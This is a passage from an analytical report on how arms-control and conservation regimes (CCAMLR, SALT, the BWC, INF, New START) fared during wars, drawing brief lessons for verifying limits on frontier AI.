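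In 2022 the commission completed most of its routine fisheries business, agreed on a resolution about climate change, and planned a special meeting on marine reserves, where it restricts or bans fishing. It created no reserves that year because Russia and China refused to agree, as they had in each of the previous five years.

The deadlock continued in 2026, when the meeting in Hobart became the tenth in a row to end without a new reserve (Heath (2026), *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*). The waters off the western Antarctic Peninsula were among those left unprotected. The delegates also failed to revise the rules for catching krill, the small crustaceans on which much Antarctic wildlife feeds. *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute* (Heilprin, 2026) reports both failures. Pressure to expand the krill fishery is growing.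 Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026) gives a more hopeful account and describes momentum for a breakthrough in 2027.

The main division over reserves is about fishing, although the war in Ukraine has probably made Russia harder to persuade. Five of the ten failures to agree on reserves came before the full-scale invasion, so the war cannot explain all of them. The last reserve to win consensus, in the Ross Sea, was agreed in October 2016, more than two years after Russia annexed Crimea. China, which is not at war, has opposed reserves throughout. Argentina, Chile, the European Union, New Zealand and South Korea have led the other camp, which Oceanographic's *Nations firm on Antarctic conservation but talks end in stalemate* describes as resisting pressure for more industrial fishing.

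*China's Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name* (Walters, 2026) reports that China, which spent a decade joining Russia in blocking other countries' proposals for reserves, now seems to have proposed its own, in a sea with a Soviet name. Walters also finds that China is seeking changes to the conservation rules that mirror ones Russia has pushed.

Existing limits have continued to work in the meantime. The krill fishery reached its precautionary catch threshold on 12 August 2026 and had to close more than three months early, for the second year running (Walters 2026, *The krill crisis*). Fleets with a financial reason to keep fishing had to stop under a rule that the members had agreed years earlier.

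### The Arctic Council

The war in Ukraine had a very different effect in the Arctic. The Arctic Council is a forum in which the eight Arctic states, including Russia and the United States, cooperate on the environment and development. Its founding declaration of 1996 excludes military security, so the members had already separated their work from military matters about as fully as they could. The seven members other than Russia still suspended their participation in March 2022. Some projects resumed that summer without Russia, and technical work with Russia restarted only gradually, after Norway took over the chair in 2023.

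One reason is that the Arctic Council has no treaty behind it and cannot make binding rules, so the seven members other than Russia lost little by stopping their participation. By contrast, a country that stopped attending CCAMLR would lose its chance to object to its rivals' decisions about who could fish and where. Russia also chaired the Arctic Council in 2022, so continuing as normal would have meant attending meetings in Russia under Russian leadership.

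The other reason is the Arctic's military importance. Russia bases many of its nuclear-armed submarines there, and its Arctic neighbours were either NATO members or about to apply. Because the two poles differ in both law and military importance, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered more.

### How much do distance and low value explain?

Distance only partly explains why Britain and Argentina did not fight in Antarctica in 1982. The fighting reached the edge of the treaty area, and both countries had stations on the Antarctic Peninsula that the other could have attacked. But capturing a research station would not have helped either side win the Falklands. Both also had territorial claims in Antarctica, which Article IV of the treaty protected against each other and against all other countries. The war lasted only ten weeks, so neither government had much time to reconsider.

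Antarctica's low military value better explains why the treaty held. In 1959, it meant that states gave up little by banning military bases and could tolerate unlimited inspection. It also left the belligerents with no reason to break the rules in 1982 or after 2022. The system has struggled most with valuable resources, such as krill and toothfish (sold as Chilean sea bass).

The toothfish dispute also shows a weakness in rules that need regular renewal. For about four decades, CCAMLR avoided any confrontation between Britain and Argentina over fishing near South Georgia, according to *Fishing around the South Georgia Islands and the 'Question of the Falklands/Malvinas'*. That ended in 2021, when Russia refused to accept a new catch limit for toothfish there. Britain licensed its boats to fish anyway, the United States moved to block imports of the catch, and an American importer sued. The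 former American official writing for the Wilson Center thinks Russia was deliberately stirring up tension between Britain and Argentina, and does not attribute this to the war in Ukraine.

Under consensus, any member can end a temporary rule by refusing to renew it. CCAMLR lost another measure this way in 2024, when a rule that spread the krill catch across several areas expired. Limits on frontier AI would probably need frequent updates as the technology changed, giving a hostile member the same opportunity.

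## US-Soviet nuclear limits during Vietnam and Afghanistan

During two proxy wars, the United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements on the nuclear missiles they aimed at each other. Moscow armed the forces fighting American troops in Vietnam, and Washington armed the guerrillas fighting Soviet troops in Afghanistan from December 1979 to February 1989. Missiles were a much harder subject for agreement than Antarctica, where no belligerent had weapons to lose.

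### The talks that Czechoslovakia delayed

On 1 July 1968, with more than half a million American troops in Vietnam, President Lyndon Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would soon begin talks on limiting strategic weapons, meaning those able to reach the other's homeland. The White House planned to announce on 21 August that Johnson would travel to the Soviet Union to open the talks. On the evening of 20 August, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told him that Soviet-led troops were entering Czechoslovakia to put down a reform movement, and Johnson called off the announcement.

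The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, almost 15 months later. The invasion caused only part of that delay. Johnson tried to revive the meeting before he left office, but his successor, Richard Nixon, wanted to review American policy first and was not ready until June 1969. Moscow then took until October to agree on a date.

The 15-month delay may have mattered. Four days before the invasion, the United States first test-flew missiles carrying several warheads, each able to hit a different target. It began deploying them in June 1970, and the first SALT agreements did not limit them. Both militaries wanted these missiles, so earlier talks might not have stopped them either. But a fast-moving technology can change a lot in 15 months, which would span several generations of frontier AI models.

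The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 stopped talks that the Vietnam War had not stopped, even though no Americans were fighting in Czechoslovakia. Johnson could hardly visit Soviet leaders days after they had occupied a neighbour without seeming to accept the occupation. How directly two rivals are fighting is therefore a poor guide to whether they will keep negotiating.

### Linkage and the private channel

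Nixon came to office believing in linkage. According to an official State Department history, he insisted on tying better relations with Moscow to other issues, including Vietnam, the Middle East and trade. Above all, he wanted the Soviet government to push North Vietnam towards a settlement.

Moscow would not, or perhaps could not, help the United States in Vietnam. In October 1969 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, read Nixon a statement complaining that American positions on Vietnam, China and Europe contradicted his talk of better relations. According to Burr (2007), *Kissinger Conspired With Soviet Ambassador*, which draws on Soviet and American records, Nixon replied that if Moscow would not help in Vietnam, the United States would go its own way. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) still opened four weeks later.

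Dobrynin and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, did much of the real bargaining. From February 1969 they met alone, without the State Department's knowledge. In January 1971 Kissinger used this channel to propose a separate agreement on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which are meant to shoot down incoming missiles, together with a freeze on long-range land-based missiles.

The private channel let each government test ideas without defending them in public, but it also had drawbacks. Dobrynin could consult experts in Moscow, but Kissinger would not consult those at the State Department. Kissinger at first agreed to leave submarine missiles out of the freeze, which caused great trouble later. In February 1972 he secretly told Dobrynin what the US secretary of state, William Rogers, did and did not know about US-Soviet relations. Dobrynin called this a "unique situation" in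 his report to Moscow.

### Mines in Haiphong harbour

Nixon was due in Moscow on 22 May 1972 to sign the SALT agreements. On 30 March, North Vietnam invaded the South with regular army units on three fronts (*U.S.-Soviet Relations and the Spring Offensive in Vietnam*). American bombers struck Hanoi and the port of Haiphong in mid-April and accidentally hit four Soviet merchant ships, according to the Nixon Foundation's *Keeping Moscow Off Balance* (2018). The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, still received Kissinger in Moscow days later. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs, excerpted in Time's *White House Years*, that he left convinced the United States could go much further before Moscow would risk the summit.

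At the end of April, Nixon was more likely than Brezhnev to cancel the summit. *Summit in the Balance*, a collection of official American documents, includes a memo of 30 April in which Nixon told Kissinger he intended to cancel unless the war went better by 15 May or Moscow agreed to announce a joint effort to end it. John Connally, the treasury secretary, helped change his mind. According to the excerpts in Time, Connally argued on 4 May that cancelling would gain Nixon nothing at home and that he should leave the dilemma to the Soviet government.

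The private channel did not help Dobrynin predict the American escalation. On 5 May, Burr recounts, he reported that Nixon was holding back from serious military action because he wanted a productive summit. On 8 May Nixon announced on television that the United States was mining North Vietnam's ports. Soviet ships were in Haiphong harbour, and the Navy set the mines to activate after three days so that ships could leave. On 9 May American planes strafed a Soviet tanker there and wounded some of its crew. The next day they bombed another Soviet ship at Cam Pha, killing Soviet sailors.

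The documents in *Summit in the Balance* show how carefully Moscow responded:

- On 10 May Dobrynin delivered a protest about the two ships through the private channel, where the public would not see it. The note did not protest against the mining. At the end of the meeting he asked whether Nixon would still receive the Soviet trade minister.
- On 11 May Nixon received the minister, who talked mostly about trade. Brezhnev's letter of the same day called the mining a flagrant violation of international law. It threatened no particular action and did not mention the summit. When Kissinger asked why, Dobrynin explained that the Americans had not asked about the summit, and added, "you have handled a difficult situation uncommonly well".
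- On 12 May Dobrynin brought a draft treaty renouncing the use of nuclear weapons. He told Kissinger that this was really the answer to his question about the summit.

Moscow also issued a public statement on 11 May complaining about interference with shipping on the high seas, though the United States had never planned any. Kissinger guessed that Soviet leaders wanted to claim credit for preventing it, and he readily assured Dobrynin that American forces would leave Soviet ships on the high seas alone. The exchange gave each side a way to look firm without having to act. Kissinger also promised to take precautions against bombing Soviet ships in port and not to escalate beyond the current level for the time being.

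### Why Moscow went ahead

The decision was harder than Dobrynin made it look. The CIA's *Kremlin Politics* (1972) concluded that there was considerable indecision and debate in private. Brezhnev wanted the summit, but the Soviet Union claimed to defend its communist allies, and the United States was blockading one of them, North Vietnam. One member of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, postponed a trip abroad, and the Soviet navy took the first steps toward a show of force near Vietnam.

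CIA analysts thought the argument peaked around 15 May. The party's central committee met on 19 May and endorsed Brezhnev's policy, and Petro Shelest, its leading critic, lost his post as party chief in Ukraine within days. The analysts inferred their dates from travel plans, newspapers and appointments. Dobrynin had delivered the draft treaty on 12 May, which suggests that Brezhnev continued preparations before his colleagues formally backed him.

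The most urgent reason to go ahead with the summit was probably that West Germany's parliament was about to vote on treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland that accepted Europe's post-war borders. The West German government had survived a no-confidence motion by only two votes in April, and cancelling the summit could have led parliament to reject the treaties. The CIA judged that Brezhnev's prestige depended even more on the treaties than on the summit. Parliament approved the treaties on 17 May.

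Kissinger used this on 9 May, the day after Nixon's announcement, when he told Dobrynin that he had been in touch with politicians on both sides in Bonn and could help assure ratification. On 12 May he promised a helpful White House statement, provided nothing aggravated the international situation. Linkage had failed to get Moscow to press Hanoi, but it gave Moscow a reason not to walk away.

Trade worked in the same direction. The Soviet minister spoke of business worth hundreds of millions of dollars and wanted loans, grain and lower American tariffs. On 4 May Kissinger had told the White House aide handling trade to "dangle perhaps a fatter carrot" than the aide's commercial instincts would suggest.

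China was another reason to keep the Moscow summit. Nixon had visited Beijing in February, and Moscow had worried since 1971 that China and the United States would combine against it. Nixon and Kissinger assumed that China would be glad to see the summit collapse. Kissinger also told Nixon, in a call recorded by the Office of the Historian, that cancelling would set Soviet relations with Washington back by 18 months even under the best conditions.

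Finally, Dobrynin wrote in his memoirs that the Politburo went ahead because the alternative was to give Hanoi a veto over Soviet relations with America. *Anatoly S. Chernyaev Diary, 1972* (Chernyaev, 2012), written by a party official who dealt with foreign communists, is consistent with this. It depicts Brezhnev bargaining with Nixon in a largely non-ideological way while American planes bombed North Vietnam. Chernyaev thought the international communist movement had become no more than an "ideological addendum" to Soviet foreign policy.

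SALT survived because it was part of a larger set of dealings with the West, and Brezhnev would have put all of them at risk by cancelling. The arms agreements alone might not have been worth the embarrassment, so the two sides were not really keeping arms control separate from the war.

### What they signed

Kissinger negotiated at the Soviet foreign ministry from 1:15 to 3:45 a.m. on 25 May 1972, according to the Nixon Library's *May 25 1972*. Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements the next day.

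The ABM Treaty allowed each country two missile-defence sites, later cut to one, with 100 interceptors at each. A country that could stop most incoming missiles might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. By giving up a nationwide defence, each country accepted that the other could always retaliate. Schelling and Halperin had recommended this kind of stability in 1961.

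The other agreement, usually called SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. It left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054. The Soviet Union could have up to 950 launchers on submarines, and the United States up to 710. The United States was ahead in bombers and warheads, which the freeze did not cover. Neither country had to scrap a working missile unless it chose to replace it with a newer one on a submarine.

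The parties checked compliance with national technical means, mainly satellites. They promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them, and they set up a commission to discuss suspicious activity. No inspectors entered either country, and no other country had to agree. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2.

Moscow still had to placate Hanoi. It sent North Vietnam a summary of the talks and offered a visit by Nikolai Podgorny, the Soviet head of state, to explain further, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The CIA's *FBIS Trends* (1972) interpreted the visit as a sign of strain between the allies and reported that Pravda was defending the new policy against unnamed critics. The Soviet Union kept arming North Vietnam. Negotiations for a second SALT treaty began weeks before American bombers attacked Hanoi even more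 heavily that December, and they continued after the attacks.

### The treaty the Soviet Union signed and broke

The Biological Weapons Convention, a much less successful agreement, opened for signature the same spring, on 10 April 1972, eleven days into the North Vietnamese offensive. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed that day. The convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, and it was the first treaty to outlaw an entire class of weapon.

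The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors or other system of verification. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States accepted this partly because it had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, regardless of what the Soviet Union did, having decided that a nuclear power had little use for them.

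The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. From 1973 it built up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when one of its senior scientists defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme existed in 1992.

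The Vietnam War did not cause this cheating, much of which took place after the war ended and while relations with Washington were fairly good. The ability to cheat undetected mattered more. The Soviet Union also broke the ABM Treaty, by building a large radar in a forbidden location near Krasnoyarsk, but American satellites found it in 1983. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation in 1989, and the government agreed to dismantle the radar.

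Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but they cannot tell from those images whether a fermentation tank holds vaccine or anthrax. AI is somewhere in between, because they can easily spot a large data centre but cannot tell from its exterior what the chips are computing.

### SALT II after the invasion of Afghanistan

President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, due to fall to 2,250 by the end of 1981, with lower limits on missiles carrying several warheads. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it.

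SALT II already faced opposition in the Senate when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The Foreign Relations Committee had endorsed it by only 9 votes to 6, and many senators thought it favoured the Soviet Union. A dispute about Soviet troops in Cuba had also delayed it. Carter might have lost the vote anyway, but the invasion ended any chance of winning it.

The two countries then mostly kept to SALT II for more than six years, although it never came into force. Carter said that the United States would observe the treaty's limits if the Soviet Union did. Ronald Reagan had called the treaty "fatally flawed" while campaigning for president, but followed the same policy in office. In 1985 he had an American submarine dismantled so that a new one would not take the country over a limit.

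Neither side had to give up much under the limits. Podvig (2024), in *Restoring Russian-U.S. Arms Control*, finds that nuclear treaties usually codified weapons decisions that governments had already made. The Soviet Union kept around 2,500 launchers and bombers and never made the cuts that SALT II would have required. American officials worried that without any limits, the Soviet Union could add warheads faster than the United States could.

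Reagan accused the Soviet Union of several violations, including encrypting data from its missile tests. In May 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer be bound by SALT II, and that November the United States exceeded one of the treaty's limits by equipping one more bomber with cruise missiles. The treaty would have expired by then even if the Senate had approved it.

### Walking out and coming back

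US-Soviet talks on intermediate-range missiles in Europe began in Geneva in November 1981, almost two years after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Soviet Union had been deploying a new missile, the SS-20, that could hit any Western European capital. NATO planned to deploy 572 American missiles in five countries in response unless the two sides reached a deal first.

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Reagan condemned it as a massacre but sent his negotiators back to Geneva. The Soviet delegation walked out on 23 November, the day after West Germany's parliament confirmed that it would accept the American missiles. Soviet negotiators also refused to set a date for resuming the separate talks on long-range weapons.

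The longest break in nuclear talks during the Afghan war was over new missiles that NATO was deploying in Europe, not over Afghanistan. Moscow had said it would not return to the talks unless NATO removed them. NATO kept deploying the missiles, but Soviet negotiators returned in March 1985, after almost 16 months.

### The INF Treaty

Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader the day before those talks began. At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Reagan came close to agreeing on deep nuclear cuts. Gorbachev insisted that the package also limit Reagan's plan for missile defences in space, Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement. In February 1987 Gorbachev separated intermediate-range missiles from the rest of the package, which made a treaty possible. His decision is a clearer example of compartmentalisation than SALT I, although he set aside another weapons dispute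 rather than a war.

The United States had begun giving the Afghan guerrillas shoulder-fired Stinger missiles. The guerrillas first shot down Soviet helicopters with them in September 1986, about two weeks before the Reykjavik summit. They were still shooting down Soviet aircraft when Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. The two leaders also discussed Afghanistan at that meeting but did not agree on when American arms supplies should stop.

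The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. These were modern weapons, but as Edward Ifft points out in a 2023 piece for the Hoover Institution, neither this treaty nor its successors on long-range weapons required the elimination of a single nuclear warhead.

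The inspection rules would have been unthinkable in 1963, when the two governments could not agree on a handful of visits a year:

- Inspectors first visited the declared sites to check how many missiles were there, and later watched their destruction.
- Each country could then make short-notice visits to declared sites, 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. That comes to 185 visits per side. Once inspectors had named a site, the host had nine hours to get them there.
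- For up to 13 years, each side could keep as many as 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

The United States had at first demanded much wider access, including to undeclared sites. When Gorbachev's government showed that it was willing to agree, American intelligence agencies and defence companies realised that Soviet inspectors could visit their own secret sites, and the United States scaled back its proposal.

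Other countries mattered more than they had in 1972. The five European hosts of American missiles had to admit Soviet inspectors. West Germany also agreed to scrap 72 shorter-range missiles of its own, a condition Moscow had set for the treaty. The treaty lasted until 2019 (Arms Control Association, *Toward a New Nuclear Arms Control Framework Arrangement*, 2022).

### Were the wars beside the point?

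Podvig argues that every successful nuclear agreement between Washington and Moscow was both a product and a part of a relative normalisation in their relations. This is a strong objection to using those agreements as evidence about negotiating in wartime. On this view, the two governments signed in 1972 and 1987 because they were getting on better, and the fighting in Vietnam and Afghanistan had little to do with it. Compartmentalisation worked only in the narrow sense of keeping some disputes out of the talks.

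The dates mostly support Podvig. The United States and the Soviet Union held six summits from 1972 to 1979, according to a State Department memo by High (1985) in *Study on U.S.-Soviet Summits, 1972-1979*. They did not hold another until November 1985, and they signed no major nuclear treaty between SALT II and INF. The INF Treaty is especially weak evidence of agreement in wartime because Gorbachev had decided in 1986 to leave Afghanistan, and his foreign minister told the Americans privately in September 1987 that Soviet troops would withdraw. The troops began to leave five months after the treaty was signed.

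SALT I is harder to dismiss. Relations had been improving since 1971, but American forces killed Soviet sailors and, within two weeks of the summit, blockaded a Soviet ally. If good relations had depended on calm in Vietnam, these attacks would have ended them. The arms talks were also part of the improvement in relations, as Podvig's wording allows, so that improvement cannot be a wholly separate cause of the talks' success.

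The wars sometimes disrupted arms control. The invasion of Afghanistan ended SALT II's chances in the Senate, and the invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the start of SALT. In both cases Soviet troops had just entered another country, and an American president could not be seen to carry on as before. Brezhnev faced a similar embarrassment in 1972, but he did not have to worry about elections or an independent legislature, and he was able to demote his main critic.

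Ifft, writing for the Hoover Institution, is more hopeful than Podvig, and cites the businesslike progress of SALT during the Vietnam War as part of a tradition of keeping arms control separate from other disputes. But Ifft mainly describes governments that kept talking and met existing obligations, while Podvig explains how they reached new agreements. SALT II fits both accounts. The United States and the Soviet Union observed its limits through some of the worst years of the Cold War, but did not agree on new ones until relations improved.

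## New START and the war in Ukraine

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or New START, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in Prague in April 2010, and it was in force from 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026. For almost four of those years, Russia was fighting Ukraine, which the United States was arming. Washington and Moscow had reached nuclear agreements during the proxy wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but New START expired during the one in Ukraine.

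### Limits and inspections

Each country could deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on up to 700 missiles and heavy bombers, and could have up to 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. Each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry, so the actual number of deployed warheads could be a few hundred higher. The treaty did not cover warheads in storage or shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has about 2,000.

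Both countries met New START's limits by February 2018 without giving up much. The warhead limit was only about 10% below the previous treaty's. According to Podvig, the terms Russia accepted also let the United States keep the ability to roughly double its deployed warheads.

Satellite images show missile silos and bombers, but not how many warheads are inside a missile. New START therefore gave each side 18 on-site inspections a year. Ten were at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could check the warheads on particular missiles, and eight were at other sites. Inspectors could arrive with as little as 32 hours' notice. The United States and Russia, the treaty's only parties, also exchanged data on their forces twice a year, notified each other of changes, and discussed problems in the Bilateral Consultative Commission.

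### From a pandemic pause to suspension

The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and at first this was not a political dispute. In February 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, the only extension it allowed. That June they agreed to start a dialogue on what might follow it. Their delegations had met three times when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the United States then paused the dialogue.

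New START itself kept working for a while, with the United States and Russia still exchanging data. When the United States tried to restart inspections in August 2022, Russia closed its sites to inspection under a clause on temporary exemptions. It complained that American visa and travel restrictions would obstruct its own inspectors. Pifer (2023), in *How the war in Ukraine hinders US-Russian nuclear arms control*, thinks American officials could have solved that problem.

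The commission was due to meet in Cairo from 29 November to discuss inspections, but Russia called off the meeting the day before. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, cited "technical reasons". Days later the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said it was impossible to discuss strategic stability "while ignoring everything that is happening in Ukraine".

In January 2023 the US State Department found that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections and failing to reschedule the meeting. It also judged that Russia had probably stayed under the warhead limit through the end of 2022. On 21 February President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. According to *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023), he said Russia would not return until the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms talks. The twice-yearly data exchange ended,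 but Russia promised to respect the limits until the treaty expired and to keep announcing missile launches, as a separate 1988 agreement required.

In June 2023 the United States offered to discuss nuclear arms control "without preconditions". In the same week it revoked the visas of Russian inspectors as a countermeasure to Russia's suspension of New START. Russia refused the offer and insisted that any talks also cover wider security questions, which Podvig understood to include limits on NATO's activities in Europe.

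### Linkage against compartmentalisation

Russia defended the suspension on legal as well as political grounds. The treaty's preamble describes two countries building a relationship on trust and cooperation. The Russian Foreign Ministry argued in *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023) that the United States had abandoned this by seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" in Ukraine. The ministry's statement announcing the suspension, *Russia suspends START treaty*, called this a fundamental change of circumstances and described arms control as "inseparable from the geopolitical, military and strategic reality". It also accused the United States of a material breach because Washington had stopped counting more than 100 launchers and bombers that it said it had converted.

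Under the law of treaties, a fundamental change of circumstances or a material breach can be grounds for suspension. But the dispute about converted launchers was years old, and Russia had extended the treaty in 2021 despite it, so the new element was the war.

The United States wanted to keep arms control separate from its other disputes with Russia. On the day of the suspension Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, said that the United States would discuss strategic arms limits "irrespective of anything else going on in the world or in our relationship". The argument for this is that limits are more valuable when relations are bad, because without limits each government has to plan for the worst it can imagine the other doing, and both can expand their arsenals quickly. Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists estimated in February 2023 that the two deployed arsenals would roughly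 double if each country loaded its missiles and bombers to capacity.

Compartmentalisation also suited the United States, which could arm Ukraine and still send inspectors to Russian missile bases. For Russia, suspending the treaty was one of the few ways to put pressure on Washington with so little harm to itself. *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty* (2023), an analysis by the Polish institute PISM, interprets the suspension as an attempt to extract concessions over Ukraine by threatening an arms race, which would have hurt Russia more. The United States continued to arm Ukraine after the suspension.

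The United States did not always follow its own principle. It had paused the wider dialogue because of the invasion, and later would not resume it until the treaty was working normally again. President Donald Trump said in 2025 that arms control talks with Russia might have to wait until the war ended (Liang, 2025, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*).

### Putin's offer and the treaty's last day

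On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. He warned that this would not work if Washington upset the nuclear balance, and mentioned American plans for missile interceptors in space. Moscow had insisted for two and a half years on linking the treaty to the war in Ukraine, but Putin attached no conditions about Ukraine to this offer. The offer covered the limits, which were the easiest part of the treaty to keep, and did not include inspections.

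Outside analysts doubted Putin's motives. Baev (2025), in *Arms Control Putin-Style Goes Nowhere*, calls the offer performative and thinks it hid weaknesses in Russia's nuclear modernisation. Re: Russia (2025), an analysis site, argued that Russia could not afford a bigger build-up than the one under way. If they are right, Putin was offering to forgo a build-up that he would have struggled to carry out anyway. But most of the limits that Leonid Brezhnev and Richard Nixon agreed to in 1972 were of that kind, and they were still useful.

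Trump called the proposal a "good idea" but never formally answered it. In the treaty's last days, officials meeting in Abu Dhabi for talks on Ukraine discussed observing the limits informally for at least six months. Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026) reported a draft plan that still needed both presidents' approval. The Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed the discussions but said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere", according to Naharnet's *Russia, US discussed nuclear arms and agreed talks need to start soon*. New START expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump wrote that he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead.

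### Restraint without talks

The end of the treaty did not immediately start an arms race. On 11 February Lavrov said Russia would respect the old limits as long as it saw the United States doing so (Isachenkov, 2026, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*). He added that Washington seemed in no hurry to exceed them. This restraint is tacit, and neither side can now send inspectors to check it. American officials had not promised to match it, and one had just pointed out that the United States could deploy weapons it held in reserve.

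The two countries also agreed on 5 February to restore high-level military contact, which they had suspended in 2021. They reached this agreement on the margins of the Ukraine talks, so negotiations about the war helped to reopen a military channel between them.

Negotiations on a new treaty have not begun, and Russian officials have given different accounts of why. In June 2026 Ryabkov said that Moscow had noticed American signals of interest, but that a full dialogue would require a change in US policy towards Russia (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, 2026). In September Peskov said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026). RIA Novosti (2026) reported on 20 October that Ryabkov saw no basis for resuming talks and that Peskov wanted them resumed.

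Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and talked for 80 minutes. Nuclear weapons were on the agenda. Their joint statement, published as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that nobody can win a nuclear war. It promises "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation, but sets no limits and gives no date. Putin and Trump both raised Ukraine in the meeting, but the statement mentions no current war. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, contrasts this with the statement from the 1987 Reagan–Gorbachev summit, which mentioned Afghanistan.

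On his flight home, Trump said he loved the concept of a deal to limit nuclear weapons but called it "a very hard thing for me as a president to do" (The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump*). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) is critical, noting that the five main nuclear powers have had a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. It calls for all five to freeze the size of their forces while they negotiate.

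### What went first and what lasted

New START failed one part at a time, over almost six years.

| Part of the arrangement | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Stopped in March 2020 and never resumed |
| Consultative commission | Russia called off the November 2022 meeting and did not reschedule it |
| Twice-yearly data exchange | Ended with the suspension in February 2023 |
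| Limits on warheads and launchers | Both countries undertook to respect them until February 2026; Russia then said it would continue if the United States did |
| Advance notice of missile launches | Continued after the suspension, under the separate 1988 agreement |

The parts of New START that needed the most cooperation stopped first. Each inspection requires visas, flights, escorts and access to the site, and either government can refuse any of these without announcing that it has left the treaty. To keep to a limit, a government only has to not add weapons. Launch notices take little effort, and they protect the sender as well as the receiver, because a rival might mistake an unannounced test for an attack.

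But the limits were less useful without inspections, because compliance was harder to verify. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) expected the United States to rely more on satellites and radars, and to have less confidence in the results. The State Department had already warned that the lack of inspections threatened its ability to adequately verify the warhead limit. By 2026, each side was mostly trusting that the other had no pressing reason to cheat.

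### Why the outcome differed from 1972 and 1987

Ukraine has struck Russian nuclear forces on Russian soil. Nobody attacked either superpower's nuclear forces at home during the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan, although North Vietnam shot down American B-52 bombers over its own territory. Russia fires conventional missiles at Ukraine from the same bombers that New START counted, so Ukraine has good military reasons to hit their bases. Moscow accused Washington of helping with the strikes, and Putin asked whether, after that, Westerners were "going to drive around our defence facilities" (quoted in SCEEUS's *Is Putin's Nuclear Rhetoric Dangerous?*). Even a government acting in good faith might hesitate to admit inspectors from a country it believes is supplying targets to its enemy. A data centre that trained frontier models and also served an army at war would raise the same difficulty.

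Ukraine's strikes on Russia's strategic bomber bases did not end the inspections, though they probably made them harder to restore. Russia refused inspections in August 2022 and called off the Cairo meeting in November, before the first strikes on the bases that December. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed several strategic bombers on the ground, but Putin still offered to keep the treaty's limits less than four months later.

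Sanctions are a weaker explanation. Travel restrictions were an obstacle to equal inspections, but a government that wanted the restrictions lifted would have gone to the talks in Cairo, where they would have been discussed.

Missile defence had divided the two countries since the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, but Russia still signed New START and later extended it. Podvig argued in 2024 that American defences cannot meaningfully weaken Russia's ability to retaliate, and that Moscow no longer treats missile defence as central. Plans for interceptors in space may have made it more important to Moscow since then.

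China's growing arsenal matters more for explaining American behaviour in 2025 and 2026. Fear of a Chinese-American partnership pushed Moscow towards a deal in 1972, but China now gives Washington a reason to avoid limits that bind only the United States and Russia. An American official told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "breakout growth" in China's stockpile was a priority, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. China replied that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage and that the two larger powers should cut first. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, told the Senate that China's build-up was instead a reason to keep the limits for now, so that the United States would not face rapid Russian growth at the same time. Trump himself had said in January that he would make a deal with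 Russia without China.

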